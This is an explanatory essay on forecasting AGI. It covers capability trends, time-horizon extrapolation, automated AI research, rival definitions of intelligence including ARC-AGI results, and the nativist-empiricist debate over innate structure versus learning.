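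Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much this matters. He studied reasoning models with published weights, using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Among models with the same pretraining loss, ECI scores rose 52% as fast as they did among the best open models overall, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. Lower loss accompanied the other half or so of the improvement. Pachocki is right that pretraining matters, but someone who tracked only the loss would have missed much of the progress. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' closed models.

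In 2026 the two measures diverged in the opposite direction, as OpenAI's loss fell sharply from its trend but the ECI and a second capability index did not break from theirs. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a suggestion METR researchers made on 5 December that models differ in how much they gain from producing more tokens, so a model's score may depend partly on how well it uses extra tokens to reason. If so, a sudden fall in loss need not cause an equally sudden rise in benchmark scores.

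### Extrapolating task length

An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled human takes. METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve to show how an AI's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. For example, AXRP's *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. That figure is the time a human would take, and the model may finish such a task in minutes.

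If the horizon doubles at a constant rate, the time it takes to reach a target is

months needed = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ present horizon)

Going from 3 hours to a work month, about 167 hours, is an increase of about 56 times, or 5.8 doublings. That takes 23 months if each doubling takes four months, and 41 months if each takes seven.

According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR originally estimated that time horizons double every seven months, but they doubled about every three and a half months among the newer models in its early 2026 update. The table applies both rates to the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 and to the horizon at a stricter 80% success rate, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model in the spring of 2026. The table assumes that both horizons double equally fast.

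| Present horizon | Doubling time | Time to reach 167 hours | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 h 50 min at 50% success, November 2025 | 3.5 months | 18 months | Mid-2027 |
| 4 h 50 min at 50% success, November 2025 | 7 months | 36 months | Late 2028 |
| 3 h 6 min at 80% success, spring 2026 | 3.5 months | 20 months | Around the end of 2027 |
| 3 h 6 min at 80% success, spring 2026 | 7 months | 40 months | Second half of 2029 |

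Some critics think the faster rate will not last. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* attributes it to companies rapidly increasing the computing power they use for reinforcement learning with checkable answers until it rivals what they use for pretraining, which they can do only once. If the boost ended soon, it would bring the older trend forward by less than a year in total. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* gives this view some support. It found that progress accelerated around the arrival of reasoning models on three measures but not on a fourth, which used coding problems that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools. Recent reinforcement learning had not concentrated on such problems.

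Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), however, reported in April in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that newly tested models had stayed on the fast trend. The disagreement about rates also matters less than one might expect, since even the slowest rate in the table gives a work-month horizon before 2030. It is less clear what that horizon would mean in practice, because benchmark tasks may be tidier than real jobs. METR also acknowledges, in the title of its November update, that the most capable systems are becoming harder to measure.

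### When AI does the research

AI research automation means AI systems doing AI research. If better AI produces better AI in turn, the process is called recursive self-improvement, and some forecasters expect it to end in an intelligence explosion, a rapid acceleration to superintelligence. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides this feedback loop into three stages: more capable AI provides more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort makes the next AI more capable. Each stage can be strong or weak. For example, ten million automated researchers would achieve little if they all had to wait for the same chips.

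METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best evidence so far. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that a small METR team spent 11 weeks on the assessment, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain why Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. But the estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Cotra judges that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration in its own safety policy. The policy defines this as progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause.

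Based on the findings, Davidson now thinks that a given rise in capability yields much more research labour than he had believed. He only slightly raised his estimate of what that labour achieves. Progress sped up without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the view that extra labour is nearly useless on its own. But chips could still cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. He also thinks that research effort yields slightly more progress than he had assumed. He now considers an intelligence explosion more likely, but says it could still go either way.

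Naam expects the loop to be too weak. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), he estimated that it would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. A simple model helps to show what this means. Suppose an improvement of size 1 enables AI to contribute a further improvement of size *r*, which leads to another of size *r*², and so on. If *r* is below 1, the total is

1 + r + r² + … = 1 / (1 − r)

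Naam's estimate translates to an *r* between 0.1 and 0.2, so the loop adds only 11–25% to each outside improvement. If *r* were 1 or more, the sum of these improvements would have no limit. Naam wrote in September, before METR published its assessment, and Davidson has since raised his estimate of one stage considerably. Even so, a company can work twice as fast while *r* remains below 1, though it would need a continuing supply of chips, money and human ideas to sustain that speed.

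The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, questions whether AI assistance caused the acceleration at all. OpenAI's progress on the ECI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and nobody attributed that to coding agents. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed only in late 2025, perhaps because it got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later. METR partly agrees, because it also thinks that factors other than AI assistance played a larger role in late 2025. If the cause was a single delayed boost, Anthropic would continue at about its new speed in 2027, whereas a growing contribution from AI would make it faster still.

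Another objection is that some improvements to algorithms help only in very large training runs, so automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips might stop finding useful ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that this weakens the case for an explosion but argues that the effect is probably small. He guesses that companies measure algorithmic progress every few months. Training runs grow little in that time, so growth in scale can't account for much of the progress they measure. He asks companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

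### How the AI Futures model produces a date

The AI Futures Project combines these links in a computer model. The model's central quantity is effective compute, which counts better algorithms as though they were extra chips. In METR's example, a developer doubles its computing power and finds algorithms that need half as much computing power for the same performance, so its effective compute rises fourfold.

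Each run of the model starts with today's effective compute and projects how chips and research will increase it. Once effective compute passes a certain level, an Automated Coder arrives, and the company can experiment faster. Later AI also acquires "research taste", the judgement of which experiments are worth doing. Better research improves algorithms, which raises effective compute further. The forecasters are unsure of most of the inputs, so they run the model many times with different values and count how often a milestone arrives by each date. They then adjust the result for things the model leaves out.

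Originally the group used time horizons to decide how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need. In the first quarter of 2026 this brought Kokotajlo's median for that milestone forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the 80% horizon he thinks an Automated Coder needs from three years of work to one. The doubling time has the larger effect. From 3 hours to a work year is about 9.4 doublings, so reducing each from 5.5 months to 4 saves 14 months. Cutting the target by two-thirds removes only 1.6 doublings, or about six months. (This is plain exponential growth. The group's forecasts also allow for doublings that get shorter over time.)

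In August the group gave most weight to a different measure, coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers. It had become uncomfortable with time horizons because nobody knows which horizon would be enough for an Automated Coder, or whether any would. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the uplift of an Automated Coder at about 20, and the doubling time of uplift minus 1 at five months. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in the spring of 2028. The new method hardly changed the forecasts. The group also accounted for the time companies need to retrain models with new algorithms, which made the fastest takeoffs less likely.

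The November revision was much larger. Lifland and colleagues kept only the model runs in which AI had sped up progress by 1.7 times by that month, the figure they had inferred from METR's assessment. These runs gave a median of February 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher. The median was later when they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, because those runs had slower growth. They also tried simpler methods. Extending the recent trend in research taste gave July or September 2027, extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated gave late 2027, and extending employees' reports of their productivity gave mid-2028.

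The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all depend heavily on data from one company over a short period. Forecasts also depend on the choice of model. METR's *Notes* include a February 2026 model by Thomas Kwa, which is based on the AI Futures model but has only eight parameters. It predicts that AI will do 99% of AI research and development around 2032. Kwa's forecast predates the November evidence and uses a different milestone.

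### Which links depend on each other

Over the past three years, OpenAI's loss hardly improved from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, but time horizons grew quickly because developers found other ways to improve their models. A forecaster who learned that pretraining had stalled again would therefore have some reason to expect time horizons to grow more slowly, but not to expect them to stop growing. Loss could also keep falling while models still couldn't do long tasks, for example if those tasks required learning on the job.

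Longer time horizons provide more direct support for research automation, since an AI that can complete a month-long research project can do a larger share of a researcher's work. In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether forecasters make this connection. They asked 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters how likely AI progress, measured by effective compute, was to become at least three times as fast before 2029. The superforecasters' median was 8%, rising to 18% if AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects. Under the same condition, the experts' median barely changed, from 20% to 20.5%. This suggests that the superforecasters linked the two beliefs much more strongly than the experts did, though the sample was only 18 people. Neither group thought that superhuman scores on day-long research tasks would be very informative,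 since many of them already expected such scores by 2027.

Research automation also supports the earlier links. If automated researchers find better algorithms, loss can fall and time horizons can lengthen even when spending on chips slows. This feedback is why one finding about Anthropic could change so many of the AI Futures Project's estimates at once. Because the links depend on each other, forecasters also risk counting the same evidence twice. The ECI and time horizons both come from benchmark scores, so reinforcement learning on benchmark-like tasks could raise both without improving research ability as much.

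Even within the feedback loop, accepting one explanation can make another less necessary. Davidson points out that anyone who agrees that progress has sped up must believe at least one stage is stronger than they thought, unless other inputs such as hiring or experiment compute also grew much faster. Someone who doubts that AI provided much of the labour should therefore credit the remaining effort with more of the progress.

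The scaling laws don't imply an intelligence explosion. The power law describes what happens when a developer adds computing power, and it would hold even if only humans could do AI research. Naam expects AI to improve faster than almost any other technology, but sees no sign of a sudden leap to superintelligence. Someone could accept every row of the time-horizon table and still agree with him.

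## What different forecasters mean by intelligence

A rising test score shows progress toward AGI only if the test measures something AGI needs, and forecasters disagree about what that is. Some treat intelligence as a single quantity that developers can keep raising. Others define it as how efficiently a system learns. Still others think the word covers many abilities with no common scale. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute much of human ability to tools, knowledge and institutions outside the brain.

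An AI that had proved several famous open theorems but learned office routines slowly would show how these views differ. A new clerk might be able to handle a company's expense claims after practising on 5, while the AI would need 200. Real systems have had a similar profile. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, an old problem about networks, yet scored poorly on puzzle games that come without instructions.

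### A single quantity

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, condensed dozens of informal definitions into one idea: intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ

where

- π is the agent, which can be any system that takes in information and acts;
- μ is an environment, which responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, according to probabilities that a computer could calculate;
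- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which is never more than 1;
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment;
- Υ(π), the weighted sum, is the agent's universal intelligence.

Nobody can give equal weight to infinitely many environments, so the formula halves an environment's weight for every extra bit needed to describe it. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10, even though a more complicated polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The weights determine which agent counts as more intelligent, and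 Legg and Hutter admit that even the choice of programming language for the descriptions can change the order.

Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low on this measure because it does extremely well in one environment with a small weight and fails nearly everywhere else. A crude program that only remembers which actions brought rewards would score higher.

Forecasters cannot use the formula to predict a date for AGI, because no computer can calculate K exactly. Legg and Hutter suggested testing agents on a random sample of environments, and Legg and Veness (2011) worked on a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. But a forecaster would also need the human score, which Legg and Hutter did not know. They wondered whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms, since so much of the brain is specialised for human senses.

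Forecasters who think of intelligence as a single quantity therefore use a substitute measure, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. They mark the level of skilled people on it and extend the trend to estimate when AI will reach that level, which they count as the arrival of AGI. Being halfway to AGI means having covered half the distance to that mark. Superintelligence also makes sense on this view, because it lies further along the same scale. The top of Legg and Hutter's scale belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that always picks the action with the greatest expected reward, given everything it has seen. No computer could run AIXI, but nothing about the scale suggests that progress should stop at the human level. People who hold this view therefore have a reason to expect superintelligence soon after AGI.

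The theorem prover would do well on most of these substitutes, since they include a lot of mathematics and little office work. Its mathematical ability would add little to its score under the formula itself, because an environment that takes 20 more bits to describe has about a millionth of the weight. Research mathematics and office work therefore both count for almost nothing compared with very simple environments. Legg and Hutter clearly define a general scale, but they don't show that any existing benchmark measures where a system falls on it.

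### Efficiency in learning

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) objects to measuring intelligence by skill. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must be good at learning, and can probably learn many other things. A chess program's skill may come from knowledge its programmers built in or from an enormous number of practice games. With enough built-in knowledge or training data, developers can reach almost any level of skill at a task. Chollet concludes that doing well at a single task doesn't prove intelligence, unless the task is to learn a broad range of new skills.

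He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills, across a chosen range of tasks. His formula is

intelligence = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ p(C) × G / (priors + experience)]

where

- θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω is the value placed on reaching it;
- C is a course of training that brings the system to that level, and p(C) is the probability that the system receives it;
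- G, between 0 and 1, is how much of the solution the system still has to work out for itself, beyond what its starting knowledge and the simplest answer to its training examples provide;
- priors are the part of the solution it had from the start;
- experience is the relevant new information it receives during training.

Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with G = 0.6, and both start with priors of 0.1. The first needs experience of 0.3 and the second needs 1.1. Dividing G by the sum of priors and experience gives 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 for the first system and 0.6/1.2 = 0.5 for the second, so the first is three times as intelligent on this task.

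On this view, a forecaster compares how much experience people and machines need to reach the same skill. If a machine needs twice as much as a person, the ratio of human to machine experience is one half. AGI arrives when the ratio reaches one for everything people can learn. Chollet thinks superintelligence is also possible, since he sees no reason why human efficiency should be the maximum. But he thinks it makes no sense to aim for absolute intelligence, because even human intelligence is specialised. For example, people navigate well in two dimensions, less well in three and hardly at all in four.

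The theorem prover is one-fortieth as efficient as the clerk at learning expense claims, but it still deserves some credit for its proofs. Its training could not have contained a finished proof of an open theorem, so it had to go beyond what it had seen. How much credit it deserves depends on how much mathematics it needed to see first.

### The ARC-AGI results

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure this kind of intelligence. Each puzzle in the original version shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, has the same format but harder rules. People need about 300 seconds for an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, compared with 30 for an original one, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24%. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*,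 reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the 2026 competition with 91.25%, and that three other teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or select a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player must discover both by acting. The designers avoided words, numbers and cultural symbols, and tried to rely only on knowledge that people may have from birth, such as the idea that objects persist. Most of the games are private and deliberately different from the public examples.

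A player's score for a completed level is

(human actions ÷ player's actions)²

with a cap for players who are much faster than people. If a person needs 10 actions and an AI needs 100, the AI scores 1%. Later levels count for more, and uncompleted levels score zero.

| Date in 2026 | System | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, standard setup | 62.7% |
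| September | GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's adapter | 99.9% |
| December | Tufa Labs, competition winner | 72.56% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra, with an adapter | 100% |

*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the July score, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the September scores. In the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapter also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and compresses long conversations. Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize observed that the model wrote down the rules of each game as logical statements and developed a shorthand for planning.

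Even the best model in March scored little more than 0.3%, which is about what a model would get for finishing only the first level of every game, as slowly as allowed. The organisers stop a run once it has used five times the human number of actions, so the slowest completed level earns about 4%, and the first level of a five-level game has one-fifteenth of the weight. Six months after those scores, an AI could learn unfamiliar games about as efficiently as the people who set the human baseline. This is strong evidence against the view that machines would need decades to learn efficiently from a few attempts.

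It is weaker evidence that AGI has arrived in Chollet's sense. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, defines AGI as the ability to acquire *any* skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and these games cover only a small part of that range. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a test made of one kind of abstract puzzle may measure aptitude for those puzzles. The score also counts only actions in the game, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves without affecting it. The score leaves out what the model learned in training, although Chollet's formula would count the relevant part.

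Training may have helped with the older tests in particular. While solving ARC puzzles, Google's Gemini 3 used the tests' usual code for colours, although the prompt hadn't included it. The foundation suspects that developers have, deliberately or not, trained models on so many similar puzzles that the models hardly need to adapt to new ones. *PotARCin* (2026) examines whether a model that finds a rule in the original test, now nearly solved, can reuse it in closely related puzzles. Such shortcuts are harder in ARC-AGI-3 because its games are private, so its results deserve more weight.

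The foundation says that humans can solve all the games, but this doesn't mean that a typical person can. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it if at least two of them finished every level.

### Separate abilities

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, described the mind in *The Society of Mind* (1986) as a large collection of specialised processes. On this view, a system's intelligence is a list of scores, one for each ability, with no rule for combining them. One system is clearly more intelligent than another only if it is at least as good at every ability and better at one or more. The theorem prover is much better than the clerk at mathematics but worse at learning routines, so neither is more intelligent overall.

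"Halfway" then depends on how someone divides up the list. An AI that matches people at 6 of 10 abilities seems to be past halfway, but if a psychologist splits one of the other four into twenty, it matches people at only 6 of 29. Arrival is better defined. AGI arrives when the last ability it needs does:

date of AGI = the latest of the dates for each required ability

Treating intelligence as a list of separate abilities favours later forecasts. Suppose AGI needs five abilities, and each has an 80% chance of arriving by 2035. If they arrive independently, the chance of having all five by then is 0.8^5, or 33%. If a single advance would supply all five, the chance is 80%. So two people can agree on the odds for each ability and still give very different forecasts for AGI. On this view, superintelligence could only mean being far better than people at every ability on the list, which is possible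 but no longer the natural next point on a scale.

Benchmark scores seem to count against this view because they tend to rise together. A model that beats another at programming usually beats it at science questions too. Human test scores follow a similar pattern, and Legg and Hutter write that standard intelligence tests all measure roughly the same thing.

But models can have correlated scores without having any general ability. If developers trained their models separately in law, chemistry and programming, and learning one subject never helped with another, a company with twice the budget would still do better at all three. To find out whether a general ability explains the correlation, an experimenter would have to train a model in one subject and see whether it improves in the others. *ARC-AGI-3* argued in the spring that reasoning models do well only in fields where they have enough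 knowledge and can get exact feedback on their answers. If so, their improvement spreads less widely than correlated scores suggest.

GPT-5.6 Sol was brilliant at mathematics but scored 7.78% on the games, which at first looked like good evidence for separate abilities. OpenAI then tripled the model's score by letting it keep its earlier reasoning and compress long conversations, so part of the gap came from the test setup. Astra closed most of the rest within two months. Someone who believes intelligence is one general quantity can fairly say that performance on the games lagged and then caught up. Someone who believes in separate abilities can reply that developers work hardest on whatever their models are worst at, so any ability with a prominent benchmark will catch up, while abilities without one may not.

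In *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence* (2024), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell described this dispute as one between two research traditions. She wrote that many people in AI see intelligence as a general capacity to achieve goals, which more computing power can increase, while many who study humans and other animals see it as specialised and closely tied to a body, emotions and social life. If the second group is right, developers cannot separate intelligence from these things and simply increase it. Mitchell also pointed out that researchers' intuitions have often been wrong. Some expected that a machine would need general intelligence to play chess at the human level, but Deep Blue did so without it.

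In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Mitchell criticised the assumption that success at a narrow task is a first step towards general intelligence. Her criticism also challenges the idea that AI can be halfway to general intelligence. Her chess example, Deep Blue, is less persuasive now because it could only play chess, whereas a single model can now prove theorems, write software and learn new games. But these tasks are all done on a computer, so success at them is little evidence that a mind without a body or a social life can learn everything people learn. Mitchell's conclusion that long scientific study should settle the matter applies best to that question.

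### Ability that comes from tools

In their exchange with Alexander, Narayanan and Kapoor count people's tools as part of human ability and deny that it is fixed by biology. A person from the Stone Age had much the same brain as a modern forecaster but could not have predicted an election, because polls, statistics and training did not exist. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor object to visions of the future that treat AI as something like a separate species.

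A forecaster should therefore compare an AI with trained people using the best available tools, including the same AI, rather than with an unaided person. A mathematician who works with the theorem prover can prove more than before, so the AI's success counts partly as human ability. The AI's score also depends on the people and procedures around it. For example, an office manager could rewrite the expenses procedure so that the AI needs fewer examples.

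Zeng and colleagues had existing models write each ARC-AGI-3 game as a computer program, test the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan. This raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13% to 95% without any change to the model. The public games are easier, and such gains may not transfer. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that a different set of tools raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97% on one game but left it at 0% on another. The foundation tries to exclude specially designed tools from its official scores because it wants to measure the model, not the ingenuity of the people who prepared it. Narayanan and Kapoor count that ingenuity as part of what people can do.

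They see no obvious way to measure being halfway to AGI. The closest measure of progress would be the share of tasks in which a skilled person adds nothing to what the AI does alone, and AGI would have more or less arrived when this was true of nearly all cognitive work. They doubt that anyone would necessarily recognise AGI even after someone had built it, partly because the concept is too imprecise. They are developing a system to warn when AI crosses thresholds that matter in particular fields, instead of forecasting a date. Crossing a threshold would be necessary for a large effect, but not always sufficient.

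Narayanan and Kapoor call superintelligence incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. They call it incoherent if it means AI that is more capable than people who can use that same AI. But this depends on whether we credit people with what the AI does. They accept that AI has far surpassed people at chess. A grandmaster who simply plays the computer's moves will match the computer but contribute nothing. If the same thing happened in science and management, people would still have the tools, but it would be odd to call the results human ability. Biology would also limit people's contribution, since a person can read and check only so much in a day. Narayanan and Kapoor's better argument is therefore the empirical one, that few real tasks resemble chess. Their predictions about persuasion and political forecasting would test it.

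### What a definition adds to a stated milestone

A forecaster can avoid much of this dispute by forecasting something observable, such as when a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI. People can check whether that has happened without agreeing on what "intelligence" means.

A forecaster's idea of intelligence affects how strongly a new result counts as evidence. Suppose two people each give a 30% chance that AI will do nearly all desk work by 2035, and then an AI proves a famous theorem. The first thinks intelligence is a single general ability, so she judges the proof three times as likely if AI will reach that milestone by 2035 as if it won't. Her odds rise from 3:7 to 9:7, or a probability of 56%. The second thinks mathematics and office work are separate abilities, so he judges the proof only 1.1 times as likely. His forecast rises to 32%, 24 points below hers.

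The effect should be smaller for milestones close to what AI already does. Both forecasters would treat a better programming model as evidence about the Automated Coder milestone. They could disagree more about office work, because they must decide how much success in one field shows about AI's ability in another.

The definition of a milestone can also favour one idea of intelligence without using the word. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel defines AGI by how well a system performs and what it costs to run, not by how much training it needed. An AI that learned each profession from millions of examples could qualify, even if it learned new work far more slowly than people do. Conversely, EconoTimes (2026) points out that Astra's near-perfect score does not settle whether it is AGI by OpenAI's own definition, which concerns economically valuable work.

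## Innate structure or learning from data

People who agree on what intelligence is can still disagree about where it comes from. Nativists hold that human minds start with much structure specific to particular subjects, such as grammar or the behaviour of physical objects. Empiricists hold that a few general-purpose abilities, combined with experience, produce nearly everything else. The dispute is much older than computers, but AI researchers took it up early. In 1950 Alan Turing hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, because something like it would then be easy to program.

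### Two theories of where knowledge comes from

The best-known argument for nativism is the linguist Noam Chomsky's argument from the poverty of the stimulus. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, set it out in roughly these steps:

1. A child has to find the correct rules of a language among many possible rules.
2. The sentences the child hears are too few and too ambiguous to exclude most of the wrong rules.
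3. Children reliably find the correct rules anyway.
4. It is not obvious how a learner with no special preparation for language could do this.
5. Children must therefore have innate biases that are specific to language.

English questions are the standard example. To turn "The man who did read the book will leave" into a question, a speaker moves "will" to the front, although "did" comes earlier in the sentence. Simple sentences such as "The man will leave" also fit the wrong rule of moving whichever auxiliary verb comes first. Sentences that distinguish the two rules make up less than 0.1% of speech to children by one count, yet most children follow the correct rule by age five.

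Step 5 goes further than step 4, since a method can exist without being obvious. Empiricists also dispute step 2, arguing that related sentences provide indirect evidence that a good general learner could use.

The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke makes a case for nativism that doesn't depend on language. She argues from experiments with infants that people have at least six systems of "core knowledge". *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (Marcus, 2018) quotes an email in which she lists them: objects and their motions, agents and their goals, social beings, approximate number, the geometry of navigation and the geometry of object shapes. She doubts that a mind could get ideas as abstract as "object" or "place" just by associating sensations.

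Neither side believes in a completely blank slate. In *Moderate Empiricism and Machine Learning*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2023) points out that a mind with no structure would learn as little as a slab of rock. Even John Locke, who compared the mind to white paper, thought people had innate faculties such as memory. Buckner therefore says the two sides disagree about how many innate concepts and learning systems there are, and how specific each is to one domain. These can range from the highly specific, such as a mechanism that makes a frog's tongue dart out at flies, to the general, such as a memory that can store any experience.

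On this account, positions form a continuum, and people can move along it, as Chomsky has. His theories of the 1980s included potentially hundreds of innate principles and parameters of grammar. Since the 1990s he has tried to reduce the list to perhaps a single operation, which combines two structures into a larger one and may be useful outside language. Buckner defends a moderate empiricism toward the same end of the continuum, with general faculties but few or no innate concepts.

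### How each theory becomes a forecast

Marcus, a psychologist and a prominent critic of deep learning, writes the dispute as a function:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

where

- a is the set of innate algorithms;
- r is the set of innate formats for representing information;
- k is innate knowledge;
- e is experience.

If a mind needs a lot of innate structure (algorithms, ways of representing information, and knowledge), developers must find out what that structure is before they can build it. Nobody can extrapolate a date for these discoveries as they can for computing power, so a nativist has reason to spread a forecast over many decades. An empiricist thinks a mind develops mostly by learning from experience. Developers can buy more experience in the form of data and computing time, so on this view the date depends on how fast spending grows and chips improve.

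Marcus debated this with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, at New York University on 5 October 2017. In its announcement, *Does Artificial Intelligence Need More Innate Machinery?*, the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness presented the debate as a version of the argument between nativists and empiricists. Marcus proposed ten things to build into AI, including representations of objects, causality, and a capacity to weigh costs against benefits. When the moderator asked about the list, LeCun said none of them needed to be innate.

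This answer is surprising because LeCun's most famous invention, the convolutional network, has one of the items built in: translational invariance, which means recognising a pattern wherever it appears in an image. Marcus quotes a 1989 paper in which LeCun wrote that networks generalise better when they contain more built-in knowledge.

Marcus's main case study is AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that taught itself Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. DeepMind wrote that a closely related program, AlphaGo Zero, had started *tabula rasa*, as a blank slate. Marcus replies that programmers gave these systems the rules, the board layout and a method for searching possible moves. For Go, they also built in the fact that rotating the board produces an equivalent position. An earlier DeepMind system for Atari video games had much less built in, and Marcus suspects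 it would have failed at Go.

The computer scientist Rich Sutton draws the opposite lesson from Go. In *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), he argues that over 70 years of AI research, building in researchers' own understanding of a problem has repeatedly helped at first, but progress has then leveled off and simpler methods that can use more computing power have overtaken theirs. His examples are speech recognition, computer vision, chess, where massive search beat the world champion in 1997, and Go, where the pattern repeated some 20 years later. He recommends building in only methods that can discover things, chiefly search and learning.

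Sutton and Marcus disagree mainly about how to classify the program's parts. Marcus counts tree search as innate structure, while Sutton counts search as a general method. The history Sutton describes is good evidence that hand-built knowledge of a subject tends to lose in the long run, but weaker evidence that no structure is needed, because he acknowledges that modern vision systems still use convolution. Forecasters also can't infer from this history which general method will lead to AGI, or when.

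Some of Marcus's evidence is now out of date. He wrote that people quickly learn the rules of new games, while AlphaZero needed programmers to supply them. GPT-6 Astra has since learned the ARC-AGI-3 games without instructions. These games rely on roughly the kind of knowledge Spelke considers innate. It seems likely that nobody programmed a theory of objects into Astra. If so, a machine can acquire such knowledge through training.

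A person can also be a nativist about children and still expect AGI soon. Nativism about children implies a late date for AGI only if machines must learn as people do, or from as little data. Marcus himself calls it an open empirical question whether AGI needs machinery like ours.

### Languages people supposedly cannot learn

In 2023 Chomsky and two colleagues wrote that ChatGPT and similar programs learn humanly possible and impossible languages equally easily. A language might be impossible for humans, for example, if its grammar required speakers to count words. If Chomsky is right, language models lack whatever restricts human learners, and their success is poor evidence about how children learn.

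Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, tested the claim by altering English text in about a dozen ways. They trained five small GPT-2 models from scratch on each version, with different random starting points. In some versions they shuffled the words of each sentence, either at random or by a fixed rule. In others they reversed all or part of the sentence, or moved the marker for a verb's number and tense four words to the right.

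Kallini and colleagues measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 5 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. The models learned ordinary English most efficiently. Random shuffles were the hardest to learn, followed by fixed shuffles. Reversals and displaced markers made only a small difference. The researchers suggest that GPT-2 has a bias towards text in which words that help predict each other are close together. This bias suits human languages but isn't specific to them.

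*Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (Ziv, Lan and Chemla, 2025) extended the experiment to nine languages, including Finnish, Hebrew and Russian, with six alterations of each. The real language was easier in 28 of the 54 comparisons, compared with the 27 expected by chance. A real language was usually slightly harder for GPT-2 than a version with the first and third tokens of every sentence swapped.

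The two results conflict less than their titles suggest. Ziv and colleagues left out random shuffles, the hardest case in the earlier study, and counted a tiny difference the same as a large one. They also used a different tokenizer and training schedule, and their reported computing time implies that they trained only one model per dataset. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) suggests that, across the literature, the impossible languages that models find difficult are just more complex or more random.

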